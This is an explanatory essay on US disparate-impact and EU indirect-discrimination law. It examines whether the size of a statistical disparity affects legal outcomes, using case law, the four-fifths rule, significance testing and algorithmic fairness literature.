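# Disparate impact and the degree of discrimination: when the size of a disparity decides the legal outcome

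## Disparate impact, indirect discrimination and statistical parity

Under the United States doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can break discrimination law by using a rule that looks neutral but excludes members of one protected group (a race or a sex, for example) more often than others, if the employer cannot justify the rule. Nobody has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The European Union and the United Kingdom have a close counterpart called indirect discrimination. Both doctrines exist alongside a more intuitive ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. US lawyers call this disparate treatment, and EU lawyers call it direct discrimination.

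A disparity can be of any size, but a court has to find the practice lawful or unlawful. Employers who set tests have long puzzled over how the size affects that finding. The question now also matters to people who build automated selection systems, because they can often choose how large a disparity their systems produce.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Disparate impact began with a dispute at a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Duke Power employed 95 people there, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 Black employees could work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. The company dropped its open segregation that year, when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination, came into force.

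The company now required a high school diploma for transfers out of the Labor department. From July 2, 1965, the day the statute took effect, new recruits to the better departments also had to pass two aptitude tests. The company later let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing a general intelligence test and a mechanical test. It set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of them would fail.

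Thirteen of the Black employees sued. The Court of Appeals ruled for the company because it found no discriminatory purpose in the company's adoption of the requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court did not overturn the finding about purpose, but it unanimously reversed the ruling. As a sign of the company's good faith, the justices noted that it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But they held that good intent does not excuse tests that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure the ability to do the job.

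Duke Power had no evidence that either requirement predicted job performance. It had adopted both without studying the question, and a vice-president testified only that the company thought they would improve the workforce in general. White employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to work satisfactorily without a diploma. Between July 1965 and November 1966, white employees without diplomas were promoted at nearly the same rate as white employees overall.

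The opinion contains little about how large the disparity was. Its footnotes give two comparisons, neither of which concerns Duke Power's own applicants. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, against 12% of Black men. In a different case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two at issue. The Court did not decide how small a gap would still have counted, and with gaps this wide it did not need to.

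The Court also limited the doctrine. It wrote that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that "discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority" was exactly what the statute prohibited.

### The three steps of a Title VII case

In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court made disparate-impact cases harder for plaintiffs to win. It held in *Wards Cove*, a dispute about Alaskan salmon canneries, that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, after which the plaintiff had to persuade the judge that the justification failed. Congress responded in 1991 by writing disparate impact into Title VII, as § 703(k), and putting the burden of persuasion back on the employer.

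The plaintiff must first show that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The plaintiff must tie the disparity to a specific test or rule and cannot rely only on the employer's overall numbers. If the parts of the decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", however, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

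The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer who fails to show this loses. (The defence is available only against impact claims. Business necessity does not excuse intentional discrimination, so it matters a good deal which kind of claim a plaintiff can make out.)

If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs, according to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

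Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan summarize these rules in the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* by describing an unlawful impact as "both unjustified and avoidable". This is slightly too favorable to employers. Section 703(k) joins its two routes to liability with "or", so if the employer cannot justify the practice, the plaintiff wins without having to identify a better alternative.

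The federal government changed its policy on disparate impact in 2025 and 2026, though a change of policy cannot amend a statute.

The second step may matter most for automated selection. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued that the doctrine is the best hope for people whom a data-mining system disadvantages, since usually nobody intended the result. But they also saw that an employer would defend the system as a business necessity. Courts and the EEOC's guidelines accept that defense when a practice predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find predictive correlations. Some of these correlations will result from earlier discrimination but may still predict performance well.

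### Indirect discrimination in EU law

The European doctrine also began in case law and was later written into legislation. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, trace it to *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, in which a German department store kept part-time workers out of its pension scheme. The rule did not mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a rule could discriminate against women unless the employer had objective reasons for it.

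The current definition of indirect racial discrimination is in Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000). It covers "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage" compared with others, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) uses nearly the same words for religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Both directives cover recruitment and selection criteria, and separate directives deal with sex. A standard example is a police force's minimum height of 1.70 metres, a kind of rule that the Court of Justice treated in *Kalliri* as indirect discrimination against women, subject to justification.

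Lawyers call the second half of the definition the proportionality test. Tobler (2022), in *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, a report for the European Commission, breaks it down into these parts:

- **Legitimate aim.** The practice serves a genuine need that has nothing to do with the protected characteristic.
- **Suitability.** The practice actually helps to achieve the aim, and the organisation pursues that aim consistently.
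- **Necessity.** No other practice with a smaller disparate effect, or none, would do the job.
- **Proportionality in the narrow sense.** The burden on the disadvantaged group is not excessive in relation to the aim. The Court of Justice rarely gets this far.

UK law puts the same idea more briefly, and asks whether the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Much of this resembles the American steps, but the burden of proof is divided differently. In the United States, the plaintiff must identify a less discriminatory alternative. In the EU, that question is part of the necessity test for justification, and once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none. The claimant also has less to prove at the first stage because, as Tobler explains, the practice only has to be liable to cause a disadvantage.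 EU law allows statistics as evidence but does not require them.

The US and the EU also draw the line between the two kinds of discrimination in slightly different places. Disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent, whereas direct discrimination does not, so Weerts and colleagues expect direct discrimination to cover more cases. This matters because an employer in the EU can justify direct discrimination only on a few grounds listed in the legislation.

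### Selection rates, impact ratios and parity

None of these definitions contains a number. Discussing the size of a disparity requires a measure, and the usual one is simple.

Suppose 200 people from each of two groups apply for the same kind of job, and the employer selects 60 from the first group and 42 from the second. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the employer selects, which is 30% for the first group and 21% for the second. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the second group's ratio is 21/30, or 0.7. This fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US agencies that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The same calculation gives about 0.35 for the diploma comparison in *Griggs* and about 0.10 for the test comparison.

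*Statistical parity* means equal selection rates, and therefore a ratio of 1. If the employer still wants 102 people in total, parity means taking 51 from each group. When a system gives people scores instead of a yes or no, parity means that the scores have the same distribution in each group. *Group fairness* is closeness to statistical parity, so it is a matter of degree, and a ratio of 0.9 is fairer in this sense than 0.7. Researchers have proposed other measures of fairness between groups, such as those based on error rates, but statistical parity corresponds most directly to the first step of an impact case.

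### Two applicants with the same score

Under a rival idea, *individual fairness*, people with similar scores should get similar treatment whatever group they belong to. This can conflict with statistical parity, although the two sound alike.

Suppose the employer chose its 102 people with a test and took everyone who scored 70 or more, which meant 60 people from the first group and 42 from the second. Two applicants, one from each group, scored exactly 70, so both got the job. The employer then decides to move to parity without hiring anyone extra, and takes the best 51 from each group instead. If the 51st-best score is 72 in the first group and 67 in the second, the applicant from the first group loses her place while the applicant from the second keeps his. Their scores are equal, so only their group explains the different outcomes.

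Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the individual idea into a formal condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, d(x, y) is how different they are for the purpose of the task, M(x) and M(y) are the chances of each outcome that the procedure gives them, and D is the distance between those chances. If the score is all that matters, two applicants with 70 points are at distance zero, so they must have the same chance of selection. Under the separate cut-offs one has a chance of 0 and the other a chance of 1. (A single cut-off is not innocent either, since it gives a 69 and a 70 opposite results. This is one reason to let the procedure use probabilities.)

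The conflict comes from the difference between the two groups' scores. If the distributions were identical, a single cut-off would produce equal rates. Dwork and colleagues proved more generally that their condition guarantees parity between two groups if and only if the groups are close in "Earthmover distance", which is roughly the average distance people's scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. The further apart the groups are, the more unequally people with equal scores must be treated to reach parity.

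Whether parity departs from individual fairness depends on whether the score measures what it should. The Court in *Griggs* pointed out that Black employees had gone to inferior, segregated schools, and a test that reflects schooling may understate how well they can do the job. If a 67 in the second group reflects the same ability as a 70 in the first, then the lower cut-off is the one that treats similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues say that their measure of similarity should ideally capture the truth about people, and they accept that someone may have to adjust it, much as some colleges add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

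A weakness of parity is that it constrains only the totals. An employer could choose the best 51 people from one group and 51 people at random from the other, and still satisfy parity perfectly.

Neither US nor EU law requires statistical parity. Under section 703(j), Title VII does not require an employer to give a group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in its numbers, and EU law permits a disadvantage that is justified. An impact ratio below 1 can therefore be lawful in both systems, which leaves open whether the size of the shortfall affects the legal outcome.

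There is some reason to think the size of a disparity should matter to the legal outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe two accounts of the purpose of disparate impact doctrine. One is to detect intentional discrimination that an employer has hidden well, and the other is to reduce unjustified inequality in who gets what. A bigger disparity would seem to count for more on either account, since it gives stronger grounds for suspicion under the first and is a larger inequality under the second. But Weerts and colleagues write that an engineer who asks what value a fairness metric must have for a system to be legal will usually hear some variation of "it depends".

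In the example, the employer selects 60 people from the first group, so a ratio of 0.75 means it selects 45 from the second, and a ratio of 0.5 means it selects 30. Neither ratio is parity, and a court could find either lawful or unlawful. Is an employer with a ratio of 0.5 still in a different legal position from one with a ratio of 0.75?

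## The claim that discrimination law is graded, and what its sources say

*Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) argues that the employer with a ratio of 0.5 is in the weaker position. The paper, by a computer scientist, a lawyer and a mathematician, first circulated that year and appeared in a journal in 2020. It presents an algorithm that moves each group's scores some or all of the way towards a common distribution, with a setting called θ that lets the user decide how far. Intermediate settings would have little legal use if courts cared only whether a disparity existed, but section 5.1 argues that courts also care how large it is.

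### From a sliding disparity to a yes-or-no verdict

The argument has four steps, and the authors say that it holds for both US and EU law.

1. No fixed number marks the point at which a disparity needs justifying, although legal scholars work with rough figures of 80% in the US and 75% in the EU. The closer an organisation gets to statistical parity, the less likely a court is to demand a justification in the first place.
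2. If a court does demand one, the organisation can still win by showing that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people it disadvantages.
3. The size of the disparity counts in this balancing, so a larger disparity is harder to justify.
4. A court will therefore call the practice either legal or illegal, but its reasoning depends on the degree of discrimination.

The paper concludes that an organisation can trade off how much it corrects its scores against the risk that a court will hold it liable.

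In support of step 3, they mention the rule that a practice may not go further than is absolutely necessary for its aim. That rule does not quite establish the conclusion. Suppose an employer with a ratio of 0.5 has no other way to find competent people, while an employer with a ratio of 0.75 could have used a test that works just as well and gives 0.9. The second employer fails a necessity test that the first passes, despite its smaller disparity. A wide gap does leave more room for an alternative to narrow it, so judging by size and judging by necessity will often give the same result. But size counts directly only when a court asks whether the burden on the disadvantaged group is excessive, and Tobler observed that the Court of Justice rarely reaches that part of the test.

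### Reasoning, risk and reform

The four steps conflate three claims, and a source can support one without supporting the others. The first is that judges give a yes-or-no verdict but base it on considerations that come in degrees, including the size of the disparity. The second is that an organisation with a larger disparity is more likely to lose. The third is that the law should respond to how much discrimination there is, whether or not it does so now.

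The claim about risk can be true even if the claim about reasoning is false. Judges might apply a strict cut-off to the impact ratio and otherwise ignore its size, while employers do not know the cut-off and think it equally likely to be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 then has a 25% chance of falling below the cut-off, and an employer with 0.75 has a 75% chance. The risk rises gradually as the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the rule is all-or-nothing. Below 0.7, failure is certain, so an employer who raises its ratio from 0.5 to 0.6 does not reduce its risk.

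One end of the scale is fairly well supported. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike, 2020) states that indirect discrimination is very hard to find once selection rates are equal. This is plausible, but it doesn't help an employer understand the difference between 0.5 and 0.75 on the scale.

An organisation may not know where it is on the scale either. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that courts use statistical parity tests to see whether a practice has already caused a disadvantage, while developers use them prospectively. A developer who tunes a system to a ratio of 0.85 on last year's applicants might get 0.78 on this year's, and a plaintiff will cite the 0.78 in court.

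*Beyond Incompatibility*, a later paper by Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), supports the claim about reasoning better than the necessity rule does. It starts from legal duties that conflict. A bank in the EU has to score borrowers accurately, so that it does not lend to people who cannot repay, and it also has to avoid unjustified disadvantages for protected groups. If the groups default at different rates, an imperfect score cannot match each group's actual default rate and also have equal error rates in both. Since the law cannot demand the impossible, *Beyond Incompatibility* argues that a court has to accept that each duty is only partly met, and that the harm to the group that does worse must be proportionate to the reasons for it.

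For small, well-secured loans they suggest a weight of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.35 for equal average scores among people who would repay, and 0.15 for equal average scores among people who would default. This is graded reasoning. But they qualify the legal part with "arguably", and they are predicting how courts will have to think, not reporting a judgment in which a court reasoned this way.

*Matching Code and Law* also tentatively proposes a reform in which regulators or courts could set different thresholds for different sectors. Selection would have to be closer to parity where it shapes people's prospects for years or concerns basic needs, as in college admissions, housing and health insurance. It could be further from parity in job applications and perhaps small loans. Employment, where both doctrines developed, would therefore fall under the looser standard.

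### Selbst's heat list

For step 4, the authors cite Selbst's *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2018), from page 165 onward. On page 165, however, Selbst writes that disparate impact doctrine treats the presence of discrimination as "a binary question": a court either finds someone at fault or finds no discrimination at all. He considers this a failing of the doctrine.

Selbst writes about predictive policing, in which software estimates where crimes will happen or who will be involved. He concludes that a statute like Title VII would not help there. He assumes there is a disparity, since otherwise there would be nothing to discuss. The police could then show that the software predicts crime, which would usually satisfy the equivalent of business necessity.

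The case would depend on whether the plaintiff could name an alternative that works equally well and discriminates less. But someone has to decide which crimes the software should predict, whether to sort them into three categories or seven, and which data package to buy from a broker. Each decision affects groups differently, and often nobody can tell in advance which version will be the least unequal.

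He illustrates the difficulty with Chicago's "heat list" of people likely to be involved in a shooting. Suppose a police department makes such a list of 400 people, and 95% of them are Black men. The list looks biased, but nobody can say by how much. Black men in the city might be more likely to be involved in violent crime than their share of the population suggests, and the department has no baseline, meaning an independent record of the true risks, to compare with its list.

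Selbst then supposes that someone did know the right figure was 45%, which would mean the other 50 percentage points came from the algorithm. The department still would not know what to repair, because the fault could be in the data, the definition of the problem, the choice of features, how finely the software divides them, or several of these at once.

Even the 45% figure is open to dispute, since Black people made up 33% of Chicago's population in the 2010 census. (The 33% includes women, so it understates the gap for a list of men, but this doesn't affect the argument.) On the anticlassification view, the law should only stop decision-makers from harming protected groups through their own choices. The police are then not responsible for the 12 points between 33% and 45%, which reflect a real difference in crime. On the antisubordination view, the law should remove inequality between groups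 whatever its cause, so the 12 points are as objectionable as the 50. Selbst thinks both views have valid arguments.

His remark about a binary question comes from this example. A finding of liability is a finding of blame, so the court must identify a human decision that deserves blame, either an intention to discriminate or the choice of a bad screening method. Selbst argues that once society accepts data mining, courts will find nobody to blame for the disparities it produces. By that logic, a competent department could defend the 95% list as easily as the 45% list.

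Selbst would prefer to treat discrimination as a by-product of data mining, and he quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil, who compared it to the toxic smoke from a factory. His remedy comes from environmental law. US federal agencies have had to prepare environmental impact statements since 1969, and he proposes that police departments prepare "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting predictive software.

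A department would explain its design choices, and measure how well each reasonable alternative works and how unequal its effects are. It would also examine how much it could reduce the disparity, for example by adjusting the scores, without making the predictions worse. The alternatives would have to include using no system, which the department would have to consider seriously if the disparity was unavoidable and too large. The public could comment on a draft. Selbst concedes that a department determined to discriminate could still go ahead.

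Selbst discusses the objection that a scheme of this kind, which makes degree central, turns discrimination into a commodity. Some people think that certain values should never be traded. Others fear that concerns which are hard to quantify will be given too little weight, or that the people who do the weighing will not be the ones who suffer the harm. He takes these concerns seriously but replies that the only real alternative to balancing is a sequence of burdens like the one in Title VII, where the court asks whether the employer's decision was legitimate and never whether the harm outweighs it. In his view, this "all but guarantees" that a legitimate business decision will win.

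Steps 2 and 3 of the graded argument depend on a balancing that, according to Selbst, Title VII does not contain. He therefore supports the claim about reform but, for US law, largely rejects the claim about reasoning. He also offers little support for the claim about risk, since he expects most users of data mining to win. The pages after 165, where the 12 points and the impact statements appear, do not support step 4 either, even if a generous reader takes the citation to mean them. Selbst is discussing there how the law should treat degrees of discrimination, while step 4 is about how it already does.

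The claim about reasoning could still be true, even though the citation does not support it. Selbst does not discuss the EU's proportionality test, and because he assumes the disparity exists, he leaves open whether its size matters at the first step of a US case.

### Hacker on the source of the bias

Step 3 also cites page 1164 of Hacker (2018), *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, an article on EU law. Zehlike and colleagues cite the article for the claim that a procedure is harder to justify the more it discriminates, and they cite page 1153 for the European figure of 75%. Hacker is an author of both works, so he presumably holds the view they attribute to him. But when he summarises the article elsewhere, he gives more weight to the source of the bias than to its size.

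In *From Algorithmic Discrimination to Algorithmic Fairness*, a blog post about the article, Hacker contrasts two situations. In the first, a UK medical school trained an algorithm on its earlier successful candidates, who were mostly white men, and the algorithm went on favouring white men. In the second, an employer's system correctly learns that people who live far from the workplace perform worse, but many of those people belong to an ethnic minority. Removing biased training data generally makes predictions more accurate, but ignoring the distance to work would make the employer's predictions less accurate.

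Hacker and colleagues apply the same distinction to justification. A company will find it quite hard to justify a disparity caused by biased training, because it has to bear reasonable costs to avoid such bias. If the groups really do differ in a quality relevant to the decision, the case law of the Court of Justice suggests that justification will be easier. *Meet the Author Series* (Calvi 2018), a summary of a talk Hacker gave in Brussels, lists this dependence on the source of the bias as the first of the article's three main observations. *Discrimination and AI* (Hacker 2022), a later set of workshop slides, presents it almost as a rule that a disparity from biased modelling is not justified, while one from a real difference is, provided the data come close to reality.

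A larger disparity is harder to justify only if the source of the bias is the same. An employer whose disparate impact ratio of 0.75 comes from mislabelled training data may find it harder to justify than one whose ratio of 0.5 reflects a real difference in job performance.

Hacker's slides do include a balancing stage, but even there he weighs something other than the size of the disparity. He criticises an English judgment about a pandemic grant for self-employed people, which the government calculated from their average profits over three years without allowing for maternity leave. He objects that the data were incomplete and that the government could easily have asked about the leave. His objection does not depend on how many women lost money or how much they lost.

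Another of Hacker's worries counts more strongly against step 3. The abstract of *Teaching fairness to artificial intelligence* on the preprint site SSRN warns that the statistical basis of machine learning generally offers companies "a fast-track to justification". The journal's abstract does not include this sentence. According to the blog post, a company can often justify its system by pointing to the accuracy of the predictions, and the victim then has to "prove the model wrong", perhaps by showing that it only appears accurate because its training data is biased.

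EU law formally leaves the burden of justification with the company, but in practice the victim cannot challenge the company's figures without the data and the model, and usually has neither. If this fast track exists, employers at 0.5 can use it as well as employers at 0.75, since both can produce figures on accuracy. A larger disparity would then make a claim easier to start but not much easier to win. Hacker therefore supports the claim about risk, mainly because of what happens at the first stage. He also supports the claim about reasoning, but describes other factors that could easily matter more than size.

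### Hinsch's single criterion

All these authors accept that the gap between groups is the right thing to measure. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch disagrees. He argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) that a computational procedure does not discriminate if its predictive values are equal for every group. A predictive value is the share of predictions of a given kind that turn out to be right.

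The employer that chose 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 42 of 200 from the other can meet this condition without changing whom it selects. Suppose that two-thirds of the people it selects from each group do well in the job (40 of 60 and 28 of 42), and that half of those it rejects would have done badly (70 of 140 and 79 of 158). The predictive values are then the same for both groups, so the procedure does not discriminate by Hinsch's criterion, even though the impact ratio is still 0.7.

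Hinsch prefers predictive values to error rates, such as the share of capable applicants whom a procedure wrongly rejects. An error rate describes people whose true ability is already known. An employer who also knows how common that ability is can use the error rate to estimate an applicant's risk of being misjudged, but Hinsch objects that this estimate leaves out available evidence about how often the model was wrong about people who received the same prediction. He discusses an airline passenger who knows that he is not carrying a bomb. The passenger can work out his risk of a false alarm from the error rate, but the security staff do not know what he knows and arrive at a different figure. Hinsch does not think that the staff must always defer to the passenger's figure. Error rates can also differ between groups simply because one contains more capable people, even if a prediction is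 equally trustworthy for both.

Proportionality is then a separate question of distributive justice. A procedure can be fair and still impose burdens that are too heavy for what it achieves. Young people, for example, may get low credit scores only because they have hardly any credit history. A low score given for moving house often does more harm to someone with a low income than to a well-paid professional. Hinsch also cares about who ends up in senior management, but he rejects group fairness as a standard for judging discrimination. If a procedure has treated every individual fairly, he finds it puzzling to say that it has treated their group unfairly.

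This is a moral argument, not a description of current law, so it bears mainly on the claim about reform. If Hinsch is right, a larger disparity can make an outcome more unjust without making the procedure more discriminatory.

The numbers in the example are a reason for doubt. Counting both those the employer selected and those it rejected, 110 of the 200 applicants in the first group are capable (55%), as are 107 of the 200 in the second (53.5%). A 1.5-point difference in ability has become a 9-point difference in selection rates, and Hinsch's criterion does not detect this increase.

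Hinsch requires reasonable predictive success from every procedure, so he could reply that a model which is wrong about half the people it rejects is too unreliable to be fair to anyone. But he holds that a procedure with too high a risk of error for everybody is unfair, not necessarily discriminatory. Suppose that in *Griggs*, Duke Power's tests predicted nothing about performance, and Black and white candidates were equally able to do the jobs. A pass would then have been equally uninformative in both groups. Oddly, by Hinsch's criterion, the company would have treated all its candidates unfairly but discriminated against none of them.

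The criterion still involves matters of degree. Hinsch allows in a footnote that parity of predictive values can leave "a range of tolerable differences", but he does not give the range. He also thinks that philosophical argument cannot determine how heavy a burden may be, and leaves this to common sense and a fair political process. A court that applies the EU directives cannot pass the question on, because it has to rule on proportionality in the case before it.

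## How large a disparity must be before it has to be justified

An employer has to justify a practice only after the plaintiff has shown that the practice causes a disparity. The size of the disparity can first matter at this stage. Courts disagree on how to measure it, and the same gap can look large or trivial depending on the measure used.

### Ratios, differences and luck

Three hypothetical employers each have two groups of applicants. One is small and selects 5 of 10 people from the first group and 3 of 10 from the second. Another is very large and selects 5,000 of 10,000 from the first group and 4,800 of 10,000 from the second. The third gives an easy test, which 98 of 100 people pass in the first group and 90 of 100 pass in the second.

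| Employer | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Difference | Standard errors | Rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 20 points | 0.9 | 50% and 70% |
| Very large | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 2 points | 2.8 | 50% and 52% |
| Easy test | 98% and 90% | 0.92 | 8 points | 2.4 | 2% and 10% |

The column of standard errors needs some explanation. Suppose everybody had the same chance of selection, whatever their group. The two rates would still rarely come out equal, and the standard error is the typical size of the gap that luck would leave between them. If p is the overall selection rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, it is

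√( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The small employer selects 8 of 20 people overall, so p is 0.4 and the standard error is about 0.22. Its gap of 0.20 is therefore 0.9 standard errors, which luck could easily produce. The very large employer's gap is a tenth as big but equals 2.8 standard errors, and luck would produce a gap that big only about one time in 200. Statisticians usually call a gap *statistically significant* if luck would produce one at least as big less than 5% of the time, which means it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

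The small employer looks worst by the impact ratio, and the very large one looks best. Statistical significance reverses the order, because it measures how confident one can be that the gap is real, however small it is. It doesn't measure whether a real gap is big enough to matter. Lawyers and statisticians call that *practical significance*, and there is no agreed formula for it.

Another difficulty is that when nearly everyone passes, the ratio of pass rates stays close to 1 even if one group fails much more often. On the easy test, the second group passes at 92% of the first group's rate but fails five times as often. If 98% of the first group passes, the second group would have to fail nearly eleven times as often before the ratio dropped below 0.8.

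### The four-fifths rule and its exceptions

The best-known American threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) issued with other agencies and which the federal government has since proposed to rescind. An impact ratio below four-fifths "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact", while a higher ratio generally will not. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is supposed to validate it, usually with evidence that it predicts job performance or tests an important part of the work.

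The same paragraph of the guidelines contains exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant in "both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's own actions have discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if the employer's special recruiting efforts have attracted an unusual pool of minority or female candidates.

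If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere. If an employer has kept no records, the agencies may infer an adverse impact from the missing data when the employer has fewer members of a group than they would expect from the labour market.

The small employer in the table breaks the rule but probably falls under the exception for small numbers. If it had selected one more person from the second group, its ratio would have been exactly 0.8. The other two satisfy the rule, but their gaps are statistically significant, and the agencies would have to decide whether they are also "practically significant", a term the guidelines do not define.

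The agencies also start with the result of the whole selection process. If that shows no adverse impact, they do not usually examine the separate tests and interviews. This is an enforcement policy, and it protects the employer less in court, because Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a particular practice.

The figure of 0.8 seems to have been a compromise, with no derivation behind it. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to Californian guidance from 1972. They found no official explanation for it, but they quote a recollection of the meeting where it was chosen. Some of those present wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. They would have preferred a proper statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not have carried one out. The federal agencies also needed a quick way to choose cases, when the EEOC had up to 80,000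 investigations a year.

As a quick screen, the four-fifths rule gives many false alarms. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule often indicated adverse impact even though the groups did not differ. If each of the small employer's 20 applicants had a 50% chance of selection, for example, one group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance about 56% of the time.

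### Two or three standard deviations

Courts' usual method of ruling out chance comes from a case about juries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how Hidalgo County, Texas, chose people for its grand juries, the panels that decide whether to charge someone with a serious crime. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, but only 339 of the 870 people it summoned over 11 years. A random draw would have included about 688.

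That number would have varied from one random draw to the next, with a standard deviation of √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The actual number was about 29 standard deviations too low. In a footnote, the justices wrote that for "such large samples" a social scientist would doubt that the draw was random once the difference was greater than "two or three standard deviations". The Court did not have to choose between two and three because the difference far exceeded both. The choice matters in closer cases, since chance alone would produce a gap of more than two standard deviations about once in 22 draws and a gap of more than three about once in 370.

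The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) shows how much the measured disparity depends on the comparison group. The federal government accused a school district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Over two years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of whom were Black (3.7%). In the city and county of St. Louis together, 15.4% of teachers were Black. At that rate, the district would have hired about 62 Black teachers. The shortfall was more than six standard deviations.

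But the city was trying to keep its teaching staff half Black, and the school district argued that this distorted the comparison. In the county alone, 5.7% of teachers were Black, which gives an expected number of 23 and a shortfall of less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was fair. It added that it did not mean to require precise calculations of significance.

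Justice Stevens reported in his dissent that one of his law clerks put the probability of even the smaller shortfall at only about 5%. That figure is about right for a test that counts only shortfalls. The usual test also counts equally large surpluses, which roughly doubles the probability, so the shortfall is no longer statistically significant. The choice of test could therefore have decided whether the smaller shortfall was suspicious.

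Both cases concerned intentional discrimination, but most federal courts came to use statistical significance, generally at the 5% level, for the first step of a disparate-impact case.

### Hair tests in Boston

Very large samples create the opposite problem from a small employer's, because the gap may be too small to matter even though luck cannot explain it. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, discusses this at length in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014).

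The Boston police tested officers' hair for cocaine every year and fired those who tested positive unless they accepted treatment and an unpaid suspension. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them former officers, argued that the test gave false positives for types of hair common among Black people. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,835 tests on white ones (0.3%). The court remarked that one could call this a difference of one percentage point or say that Black officers were five times as likely to test positive. Over all eight years, the gap was 7.14 standard deviations.

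The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99. The trial judge used pass rates and ruled for the city. Califano and Kappelman (2012), writing on a law-firm blog, quote his view that looking at failure rates "eludes the point of the Four-Fifths Rule", since the rule is about whom an employer selects.

The First Circuit disagreed and held that plaintiffs can establish a disparate impact without proving practical significance. It acknowledged good arguments for requiring that proof: the EEOC's guidelines treat practical significance as relevant, tiny gaps are unlikely to result from the hidden prejudice that the doctrine partly exists to uncover, and a large enough sample makes almost any difference statistically significant. If a coin lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million flips, the result is statistically significant, though it amounts to only one more tail than expected in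 every thousand flips.

The court, however, found practical significance "impossible to define in even a remotely precise manner". Judges could not explain it to a jury, and employers could not predict the result.

The four-fifths rule did not solve the problem either. The court imagined a police force with 500 Black officers and 1,200 white ones, where a new policy leads to the dismissal of 90 Black officers and no white ones. The policy satisfies the rule because 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs, which is more than four-fifths of the 100% rate for white officers. If one compares dismissal rates instead, dismissing a single Black officer and no white ones would break the rule. Giving a pay rise to 12 white officers and 3 Black officers (1% and 0.6%) would also break it, though this would harm far fewer people, and much less severely, than the 90 dismissals.

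The court doubted that any single numerical threshold would be better, because practical significance also depends on how serious the harm is. A slight increase in a drug's mild side effects may be acceptable even when the same increase in deaths is not. Similarly, losing a job over supposed cocaine use is worse than doing badly on one part of a promotion exam.

The judges expected other parts of the case to protect employers from trivial claims. A small gap is rarely statistically significant unless the sample is very large. If the employer justifies its practice, the plaintiff must then prove that some alternative would produce a smaller gap, which is harder when the gap is already small. The court saw no reason to keep a practice that the employer cannot justify just because it harms few people. The plaintiffs in *Jones* had won only the first step, proving a disparity, and the case went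 back to the trial court for the other two, as the First Circuit recalled in a later opinion.

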